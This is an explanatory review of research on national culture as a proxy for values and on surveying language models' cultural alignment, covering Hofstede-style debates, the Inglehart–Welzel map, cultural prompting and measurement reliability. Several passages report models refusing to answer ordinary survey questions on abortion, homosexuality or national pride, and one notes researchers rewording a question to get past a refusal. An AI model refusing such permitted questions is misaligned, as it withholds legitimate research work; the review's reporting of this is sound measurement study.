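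Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away, though they did not compare such lawyers directly. They limit the claim to values in Hofstede's sense and accept that country may be the best proxy for language, customs or artefacts. A country label could therefore be a reasonable proxy for culture in a test about food but a poor one in a test about attitudes to authority.

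### The case for countries

It is reasonable to expect some national pattern in values, because schools, laws and much of the media operate within national borders, and travel was slow and expensive for most of history. But Gupta and Ferguson's objection to national units is especially strong for places like Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

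In *On “Nationology”* (2021), Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov reply that the low percentages are not evidence against national culture, because culture is collective by definition and the percentages reflect differences between individuals. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people towards a centre, with subcultures orbiting within it. To see the centre, they argue, researchers have to average over many people, which cancels out random differences between them. They call this the "miracle of aggregation".

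The two-country example shows how large the effect is. Instead of comparing individuals, suppose a researcher compares the averages of groups of 100 people, chosen at random within each country. Averaging reduces the variance within countries from 1 to 0.01, and the share that country explains becomes:

0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.01) ≈ 0.86

For the same people, country explains 6% of the variance in values between individuals and 86% of the variance between groups. The first figure is more relevant to a chatbot that answers one person at a time, and the second to a developer who has to choose one default for a whole country.

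Random groups would produce this result even if national differences were small, so the result alone is weak evidence for national culture. Real towns and regions are a harder test because they differ in wealth, religion and ethnicity. *On “Nationology”* reports that nations still explained most of the variation between towns and regions in the World Values Survey, and that ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups explained very little more.

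This last finding seems to contradict Taras and colleagues, but the calculations differ. Taras and colleagues tested each grouping separately, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues measured how much the other groupings explained beyond what country already explained. If most people in a country share a religion, the second method attributes to country any differences in values that country and religion could both explain.

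In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) grouped 299 regions in 28 countries by how similarly their residents answered 26 questions about values, ignoring which country each region was in. If national culture were unimportant, regions of different countries should have mixed together. In sub-Saharan Africa, where borders are often said to matter least, 58 of the 64 regions grouped with others from their own country.

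Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objects that comparing regions can hide differences between the groups that matter. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will match the national average however much the groups differ. The number of regions also depended on administrative divisions, so small Rwanda had 12 and large Ethiopia had five. He repeated the test using the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, and sorted ethnic and language groups instead of regions.

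In the 26 sub-Saharan countries where van Pinxteren could compare several groups, 126 of 187 groups, or 67%, clustered with others from their own country. Minkov and Hofstede's figure for regions was 91%. All nine groups in Botswana fell into one cluster, but Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters and Uganda's 14 into nine. Even 67% may overstate the influence of nationality, because the Afrobarometer's questions are mostly about democracy and government, and van Pinxteren kept only those that correlated with published scores for countries, which could favour questions on which countries differ. On this evidence, a benchmark designer could reasonably use "Botswana" as a label, but would need a better reason to use "Uganda".

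Values can also differ between regions of the same country. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* analyses answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and finds that the regions differ along a dimension of individualism and collectivism similar to the one that separates countries. A test that uses one set of values for all of Russia would miss these differences.

In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) attribute some of the confusion to two research traditions with different goals. One studies how culture shapes individual minds, and the other, which Hofstede pioneered, studies differences between societies. Language model researchers often borrow from both, for example by using a society's score to judge how well a model imitates one of its members.

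### Cultural distance and religion across borders

Researchers can also measure how far apart two groups are on a whole questionnaire. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) adapted the fixation index, which population geneticists use to compare gene frequencies, to answers in the World Values Survey. Suppose 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% in another, equally large, do. The variance of a yes/no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who agree. It is 0.25 for the two countries together and 0.24 within each, so the index is:

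(0.25 − 0.24) / 0.25 = 0.04

A gap of 20 percentage points between two countries accounts for only 4% of the variance in their answers. Averaging this share over many questions gives a measure of cultural distance, which researchers can compute for any two groups, not only countries.

*Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) compared the values of religious groups using data from 88 countries. People who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike than people who didn't, both within countries and across borders, even when the researchers left out explicitly religious questions. Non-religious people in different countries also resembled each other. But country still predicted people's values better than religion did. This suggests that a test that records both country and religion can be more informative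 than one that records only one of them.

### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

All these comparisons assume that a question works in the same way in every country. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. A simple model of an answer is:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is what the researcher wants to measure, and the loading is how strongly it affects the answer. The intercept is the answer that people tend to give when the value is at zero. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

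- Configural: the same questions go together in every country.
- Metric: the loadings are also equal, so a difference in the value changes the answer by the same amount everywhere.
- Scalar: the intercepts are equal too, so people with the same value give the same answer on average, wherever they live.

Suppose a survey asks how important it is to be rich, and one country's translation uses a word for "rich" that sounds greedy. People there may all choose a lower answer than they would with a neutral word. The question's loading could be the same as elsewhere, but its intercept would be lower, so the country would appear less materialistic than it is. A researcher could still study whether young people in that country care more about money than old people do. But comparing the country's average with another's would be misleading, because that requires scalar invariance, which includes equal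 intercepts.

International surveys exist largely to compare countries, as *Comparative Survey Analysis* (Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig, 2018) points out, but the evidence that they can do so validly is mixed. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises this evidence for researchers who test language models. One analysis found that value measures from the World Values Survey lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Others found metric invariance for the shorter Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey.

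Wightman and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are stable enough across Europe for their purposes. That is reasonable for studying how values relate to other variables, but comparing national averages requires more than metric invariance. When a model agrees less with one country than another, some of the gap could come from the wording of the questions.

### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

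Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey partly because the World Values Survey's questions and results are probably in models' training data. Their data came from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, interviewed in 2023 and 2024. They chose 47 questions, 21 of them from the Schwartz questionnaire. The others covered subjects such as trust, climate change, the European Union, gay rights and gender equality.

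They put the questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each and only in English. The prompts did not mention a country or ask the model to adopt a persona. Each model's most frequent answer counted as its position. The main analysis used only the 45 of 53 wordings that all ten models had answered, because at least one model refused each of the others every time. (Three questions about climate change had three wordings each.) Several of the excluded questions were controversial, such as one on whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, so the analysis may leave out some of the sharpest disagreements.

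For each person, model and question, they calculated an alignment score:

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person chose 2 on a five-point scale and the model chose 4, the score would be 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model. Across all respondents, the models' averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

A model can have a high average without sharing people's values. If it always chose the middle of a five-point scale, it would never score below 0.6, because no one's answer could be more than two points away. Mistral Large did tend towards the middle. Wightman and colleagues therefore focused on differences between groups of people, which were fairly similar across models.

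People with more education, higher incomes and fewer financial worries agreed more with the models. Average scores were 0.0385 higher among people with the most comfortable household finances than among those with the least comfortable. Protestants scored about 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, a wider gap, while women and men differed by less than 0.01. People living on farms or in the countryside scored above average, as did those who spent the least time online. These two results don't fit the idea that models favour a connected urban elite.

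The widest gap was between countries. Sweden's average was 0.0896 above Bulgaria's, or a little under half a point per question on a five-point scale. Some of this difference is expected, because the highest and lowest of 30 groups will usually be further apart than the highest and lowest of three or four.

#### Does the mix of people explain the gap?

Sweden and Bulgaria differ in education, religion and income, so the gap between them might only reflect who lives there. To check, Wightman and colleagues recalculated each country's average as if all 30 had the same mix of people. They trained a program to estimate, from 15 characteristics, the probability that a respondent lived in his or her actual country. They then gave each person a weight:

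weight = survey weight × 1 / estimated probability

People who were unusual for their country therefore counted for more than typical ones. For instance, if Muslims with doctorates were rare in a country's sample but common in Europe as a whole, the weighting would increase their influence on that country's average.

After weighting for 15 social characteristics, the countries stayed almost as far apart as before. The standard deviation of the countries' averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. The largest proportional fall was about 15%, for Mistral Large. Wightman and colleagues conclude that social composition, as far as these characteristics capture it, doesn't account for the national differences. One weakness is that the weights didn't fully even out religious denomination, the characteristic with the widest gap in alignment.

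#### How much country explains

Wightman and colleagues also tried to predict each person's alignment score from country alone, from the 15 characteristics alone, and from both. They tested each method on people whose data they had not used to develop it.

Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variance for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every model, country explained about as much as the 15 characteristics together, or more. Country and the characteristics combined explained the most, from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Adding country to education, religion and the other characteristics improved the predictions more than it would have if country were only a stand-in for them.

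They made the predictions with both a simple sum of effects and a method that can detect combinations, such as education mattering more in one country than in another. The second method did only slightly better in most cases, so the same kinds of people seem to agree more with the models across most of Europe, and country shifts everyone's score up or down.

When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 Schwartz questions, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less relative to the 15 characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, country still explained far more than the characteristics did. They suggest that the wider set of questions captures a country's political climate and media as well as its values. Country is a more useful proxy for opinions about the European Union or gay rights than for how much people care about adventure or tradition.

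These percentages measure how much country explains people's agreement with a model, not how much it explains their values. Suppose everyone in one country answers 1, everyone in another answers 5, and the model answers 3. Country explains all of the variance in people's answers but none of the variance in their alignment scores, because everyone is two points from the model. The percentages also depend on the model, ranging from 7.3% to 27.8% across the ten models even though the respondents and their values were identical for all of them. They aren't comparable with Hofstede's 4.2%, which concerns people's own answers to survey questions.

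The study has other limits. When Wightman and colleagues resampled DeepSeek V4's replies, its most frequent answer could change on 23 of the 45 questions, though the differences between groups of people remained stable. The researchers used only one wording of each prompt. The study also covers only Europe, and a person's country could explain more or less about their values elsewhere.

Even so, the result is a problem for both sides of the older dispute. Studies that compare models only with national averages, as Tao and colleagues (2024) did, miss differences between social groups. But a study that recorded education, income and religion but not country would also miss a great deal.

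### Consensus within a country

An average also doesn't show whether people in a country agree with each other. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, estimates this from people's answers. It was designed for cases where a researcher doesn't know the right answers, such as which illnesses the people of a village consider contagious. If the villagers share an understanding, those who know it well should give similar answers, while those who don't should differ from them and from each other.

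*Carefully Considering Culture* applies the theory to the World Values Survey in these steps:

1. Put the answers in a table, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question on a subject.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate.
3. Find the single pattern that accounts for as much of these correlations as possible (the first eigenvector of the table of correlations).
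4. Give each respondent a competence score between 0 and 1 for how closely he or she follows the pattern.
5. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to respondents with higher scores. The result is the consensus answer.

The strength of the consensus is the share of variance that the first pattern explains:

VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + ... + λₙ)

The λs are the eigenvalues, which measure how much each successive pattern contributes. A high VE means one shared pattern fits most people, while a low VE means there may be little or no consensus. Someone who disagreed with everyone else would get a low competence score even if they understood the others' views perfectly.

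Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor used 146 questions on 12 subjects in ten countries. They chose five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with high diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several older open models, how someone from each country would answer. Each model received six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of answers per country.

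They estimated the consensus separately for people and for models, then calculated the share of questions on which the two consensus answers matched after rounding. They also subtracted the human VE from the models' VE. A positive difference means the models agree among themselves more strongly than people do.

| Subject | Matching answers, diverse countries | Difference in VE, diverse countries | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Difference in VE, less diverse countries |
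|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | +0.228 | 88% | +0.121 |
| Religious values | 100% | +0.167 | 80% | +0.176 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −0.031 | 36% | −0.305 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +0.202 | 48% | +0.150 |
| Economic values | 28% | +0.139 | 32% | +0.082 |

Pothugunta and Lalor identify three patterns of failure. The first, which they call consensus inflation, appeared on corruption and religion, where the models usually matched the human consensus but exaggerated its strength. The second, a consensus gap, appeared on happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, where the models' answers neither matched people's nor agreed with one another as much as people's did. The third, a heterogeneity gap, appeared on science and economics, where the models gave similar answers that mostly differed from people's. This last pattern is probably the most troublesome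 for users, because asking a second model would seem to confirm the first one's mistake.

The sample questions on happiness and well-being ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe at home. People in a rich country may give similar answers because few have experienced such hardship, not because they share values. The models' failure on these questions may therefore have more to do with knowledge of living standards than with culture. Happiness and well-being was also the only subject on which the difference in VE between the two groups of countries remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 12 subjects.

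Consensus inflation may come partly from the prompts. The survey asked thousands of individuals for their own views, while the researchers asked each model how "someone" from the country would reply. A model that knew exactly how the country's people had answered could still reasonably give the most common answer every time. Its sixty replies would then be identical, and it would appear to miss the country's diversity of views. Asking each model what percentage of people chose each answer would help show whether the prompts or the models were responsible. If a model estimated that 90% of Mexicans gave an answer that only half of them had given, it would be exaggerating the consensus.

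## Giving values surveys to language models

Researchers usually compare a model's values with a country's average survey answers, even when people there disagree widely. They ask the model survey questions, convert its answers into scores or a point on a cultural map, and measure the distance to each country's average.

Two studies from 2023 helped establish the approach. Yong Cao and colleagues gave Hofstede's questionnaire to an OpenAI model in five languages and asked it to answer as someone from China, Germany, Japan, Spain or the United States, but it misrepresented the local values. Esin Durmus and colleagues combined questions from the World Values Survey and Pew surveys into GlobalOpinionQA, and asked a model how someone from a given country would respond. According to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026), naming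 a country sometimes led the model to justify its answers with stereotypes.

The best-known result comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which placed OpenAI's models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first version covered three models, and the final version, from 2024, compares five, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories.

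### From ten answers to a point on a map

Tao and colleagues used the ten survey questions that produce the map:

| Subject | What the respondent has to answer |
|---|---|
| Happiness | How happy they are, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) |
| Trust | Whether most people can be trusted, or one needs to be very careful |
| Authority | Whether greater respect for authority would be good, bad or neither |
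| Petitions | Whether they have signed one, might do so, or never would |
| God | How important God is in their life, from 1 to 10 |
| Homosexuality | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 |
| Abortion | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) |
| National goals | The two most important of four: order, more say in government, fighting rising prices, free speech |
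| Children's qualities | Up to five of eleven, such as independence, obedience and religious faith |

Several of these questions have no true answer for a language model, which has no nationality and has never signed a petition. The researchers therefore began the prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and instructed the model to reply with only a number or an option. For every model except GPT-3, they repeated each question with ten versions of the opening, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to zero. At that setting, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

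They turned the answers into a position as follows:

1. Standardise each answer, by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation of the human answers.
2. Combine the ten standardised answers into two scores, PC1 and PC2. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. Tao and colleagues ran it on 393,536 survey responses.
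3. Rescale the scores to fit the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values.
4. Measure the straight-line distance between the model and each country:

d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

The two scores account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models could have the same position on the map and still answer questions about abortion differently.

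GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, which includes tolerance of foreigners and homosexuality, gender equality and concern for the environment. They differed more on the axis between traditional and secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average.

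Tao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the English prompts, the training text, the developers' values and the human feedback used in training, but they did not test these explanations. The prompt's wording also makes the result ambiguous. The answers could show the model's default values, or they could describe an average human being, as the prompt literally instructed. In the second case the description is inaccurate, because most people in the world don't answer the way Finns do.

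### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues then changed the opening to "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]", a technique they call cultural prompting. It reduced the average distance for every model:

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
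| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The averages hide large differences between countries. For GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distances to Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan also increased greatly.

When the prompt names no country, GPT-4o's answers have a single position on the map, and some country is bound to be near it. So although naming the country appears to have made Finland's result worse, the earlier figure was not evidence that the model knew much about Finland. Only the second figure, from the prompt that names Finland, tests whether the model can report what Finns think.

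The way a prompt introduces the country matters too. Wedgwood and colleagues gave four newer models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of language and country. In one condition they said that the user was from the country. In another they asked the model to answer as a person from there, as Tao and colleagues had done, and in a third they asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured how far each prompt moved the model towards the country's real answers, compared with its reply to the plain question in English:

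movement = distance of the plain reply − distance of the new reply

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.007 closer to a country's survey answers when it was told the user's country, 0.031 when it played a person from the country, and 0.073 when it predicted how people there would answer. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three prompts gave almost the same result. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and had more trouble with democracy and trust in institutions. Some of the errors that Tao and colleagues found may therefore come from asking a model to play a person instead of asking it to predict people's answers.

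After its best improvement, GPT-5.4 was still an average distance of 0.270 from the human answers. This distance could not have reached zero, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single reply with the answers of a whole population. If 62% of people say yes and 38% say no, the best possible single reply is "yes", and its distance is 0.38.

### A pull towards the average

A model can change its answers according to the country named in the prompt and still understate the differences between countries. Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to ten models, five American and five Chinese. They asked each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. When they averaged the results over all the models, the 20 countries had very similar profiles, near the middle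 of most scales, while the real countries were much further apart.

This makes simple distances misleading. India had the smallest error of the 20, but its real scores are also close to the global average, so the models could get India nearly right without knowing anything about it. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this with a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / models' distance from the country

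A program that gave the global average for every country would score 1 each time, since the two distances would be equal. The United States scored highest, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. India scored 1.02, and Bangladesh scored lowest, at 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so the models, taken together, did worse for them than that program would have. Even the Chinese models matched the United States better than China.

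Sukiennik and colleagues also report that countries with a larger economy and more web content in their language had higher ratios. The United States is so far ahead of the others on all these measures that it could account for much of the correlation by itself.

The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones seem to do better. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries, using the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They asked each model what share of a country's population would choose each option, repeated the question ten times and averaged the replies. This avoids comparing a single answer with a whole population.

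When the prompts named only the country, the average error ranged from 0.153 for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen. A program that put every country at the centre of the map would have had an average error of 0.40, about twice as large. Daryani and colleagues scaled their map differently from Tao and colleagues, so distances on the two maps aren't comparable. Errors varied more between countries than between models, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

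To check for a pull towards the average, they divided the spread of a model's country positions by the real spread. A ratio of 1 means the model keeps countries as far apart as they really are. Claude scored 0.65 on the traditional–secular axis and 0.88 on the self-expression axis, and Qwen 0.77 on self-expression. The other five ratios did not differ significantly from 1. The pull that Sukiennik and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of language models. It isn't clear what weakened it, because the models, the questionnaire and the answer format all changed between the two studies.

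Newer models still have trouble tracking changes in a country's values. When Daryani and colleagues named no year in the prompt, the models' answers for a country best matched a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models convincingly reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 model-country pairs. Researchers who survey models instead of people to study changing attitudes could therefore miss much of the change.

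### Three assumptions behind the method

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether a model has a cultural position to measure. They identify three assumptions in this kind of research:

- Stability: a model's cultural alignment stays much the same when researchers change the form of a question but not its meaning.
- Extrapolability: if a model matches a culture on a few issues, it will match that culture on others.
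- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model adopt a particular culture's perspective.

They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

#### Stability

For the first test, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, so that a scale might start with "not at all important" instead of "very important". They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of the answer format for a difference between countries.

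They also looked for cultural preferences in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for reasons before the rating shifted their preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their preference on power distance by only 0.015. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach significantly affected three of the six dimensions.

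The letters are weaker evidence than the survey questions. A letter that emphasises short-term thinking may be a worse job application, so a preference against it may not be cultural. A model that reasons first may also detect things it would otherwise miss, which changes the task as well as the format.

#### Extrapolability

For the second test, the models answered Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. Khan and colleagues sorted the countries into clusters by their scores on all six dimensions, then repeated the sorting with every smaller set of dimensions. The clusters based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension clusters hardly better than chance.

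The same was true of the real countries' scores, where knowing one of a country's scores doesn't tell a researcher much about its others. This is a good reason not to call a model "Japanese" because it matches Japan on one dimension, but it isn't a defect of language models. The test of the models is flawed because each model answered for a different 13 countries, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between models.

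#### Steerability

For the third test, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. They divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people of different countries. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, the models' answers were further from a country's answers than other countries' answers were. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from an earlier study, and 1.94 with a prompt that an optimising program had improved by adding examples of questions and human answers.

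The ratio of 6.14 is too large to come only from a lack of cultural knowledge. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, that ratio would put the models roughly 0.7 away from people on a scale of length 1. Choosing among four options at random would usually miss a country's average by about 0.4. Models that do much worse than chance have probably used the scale incorrectly or replied in a form that was misinterpreted in the analysis. Examples would correct such mistakes, which could explain why the second prompt did so much better. Its ratio of 1.94 is therefore more useful, though still poor.

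#### The missing neutral option

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed claim about GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues had prompted the model to choose between outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, without giving it an option to indicate indifference. They concluded that it valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States.

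Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries received the same score.

GPT-4o may have given neutral answers because it learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply, and it may still lean one way when it has to decide. The forced choice would then be informative about a system that has to put somebody first, such as one that allocates scarce medical supplies. But it would be a mistake to call that leaning a deeply held value if adding one option makes it disappear. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their test plans in advance, so that they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result.

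### Noise and signal

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) separate instability, which Khan and colleagues treat as one problem, into randomness and sensitivity to wording. They gave the ten questions from Tao and colleagues' study to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several Chinese models and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers.

To measure randomness, they repeated the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices. To measure sensitivity to wording, they used 30 openings: the ten from the original study, ten friendlier versions ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and ten blunter ones ("Answer ... directly and decisively"). They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

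noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The third, which they call the cultural signal, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. On the importance of God, for example, the answers of Gemma2-2B had a standard deviation of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across prompts, while the models' averages had a standard deviation of 1.90:

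(1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65

The model's answers therefore varied so much that a single answer would not reliably distinguish it from the other models. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio on the same question was only 0.38.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, or 42%, and above 2 for 14. Three more pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The questions on abortion and national goals were the least reliable, and those on children's qualities and respect for authority were the most. Changing the tone of the opening moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some pairs of countries. This was the extreme case, and Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11.

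The term "cultural signal" is misleading, because it refers to the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose all 12 models said they were very happy, apart from an occasional slip. The spread between them would be so small that even rare slips could push the ratio of noise to signal above 1, although it would be clear how the models answer. Adding one eccentric model would increase the spread and make all the others look more reliable. The ratio shows whether a question distinguishes these 12 models. To find out whether the question also shows which country a model resembles, researchers would have to compare the noise with the spread between countries.

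Nine of the 12 models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training). Of the 87 pairs from these nine models, 40 were unreliable, compared with nine of the 30 from the three larger commercial models. Six of those nine came from GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only one, but Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed, so its ratios may be too low. On this evidence, the overall rate of 42% is a poor estimate for the models most people use, though GPT-4o's results show that a large model can be unreliable too.

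A model can also have a low ratio even when its answers change with the opening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57 on homosexuality, well below the threshold, but 25 of the 29 alternative openings produced a different answer from the first. The ratio stayed low because answers varied even more between models than between openings.

Refusals cause another kind of gap. Llama 3.1-8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 openings, and AceGPT did not answer the one on national pride, so neither has a position on the map. These are some of the questions on which countries differ most. Nguyen and Ahmad tried to get around AceGPT's refusals by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. The new wording made this question the least reliable of the ten, and they went back to the original.

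Researchers also disagree about how many answers to collect. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that estimates of alignment stabilize only after about 100 sampled answers, ten times as many as Nguyen and Ahmad used. It also found that taking only a model's most likely answer, as Tao and colleagues did, gives a wrong estimate of how well the model matches people.

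### What replicates

Later studies have mostly confirmed the broad Western lean. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expressive half, including the four Chinese ones. Their average position was 0.39 units from the one Nguyen and Ahmad took from Tao and colleagues for comparison. The lean is weaker but still present when the prompt names a country. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, and the fourth, Gemini, did not.

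The precise positions that these surveys assign to models have not proved reliable. Tao and colleagues put GPT-4o 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from Switzerland, but that difference of 0.25 is small compared with the shifts that a change of tone can cause. Claiming that GPT-4o's values are Finnish and not Swiss would require much better evidence than ten questions in English. It is safe to say that its default answers are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, because that difference is almost 4 units.

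The order of models on a values scale may be more stable than their individual scores. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action that represent opposite ends of an Inglehart–Welzel axis. They varied the topic and whether the model gave advice, acted, chose for someone or judged someone's behaviour. Eleven models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order.

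The stable order could instead result from the position of the options. Didenko and colleagues always presented the two options in the same order in the main test. They could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of these. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high on every topic and in both languages, whatever its values. The researchers found no substantial effect of option order in a pilot, but they didn't keep enough details of the pilot to show that it could have detected one.

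Habits like this are common. Psychologists often include pairs of statements with opposite meanings in their questionnaires, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' answers to opposing statements and found that their apparent consistency came mostly from response bias, such as a tendency to agree with everything. Didenko and colleagues cite estimates that such bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Those figures come from psychological questionnaires, but the same bias could affect answers to the map's questions. A model that favoured high numbers would appear both tolerant of homosexuality and very religious.

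### Questionnaires and concrete situations

Even a perfectly stable answer to a questionnaire might not predict what a model does elsewhere. People's answers to the World Values Survey have some connection with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues themselves warn against assuming the same of models. Didenko and colleagues describe a study called STONIC that compared models' answers to a Schwartz questionnaire with what they wrote about specific situations. In the 14 cases that allowed the comparison, the typical correlation between the two rankings of values was 0.04, which is practically zero.

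People, too, are less consistent than the questionnaires suggest. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They filled in questionnaires based on Schwartz and Hofstede. They also chose questions about realistic situations, on subjects such as family, work and religion, that they considered important and distinctive in their own culture. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered to the decision and wrote a response.

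Yao and colleagues then checked whether a person's questionnaire could predict these rankings. For example, someone who put tradition above achievement on the questionnaire would be expected to rank tradition higher when both values were relevant to a situation. These predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on other people's questionnaires were less accurate the more those questionnaires differed from the person's own, so the questionnaire did contain some information about the individual, but very little.

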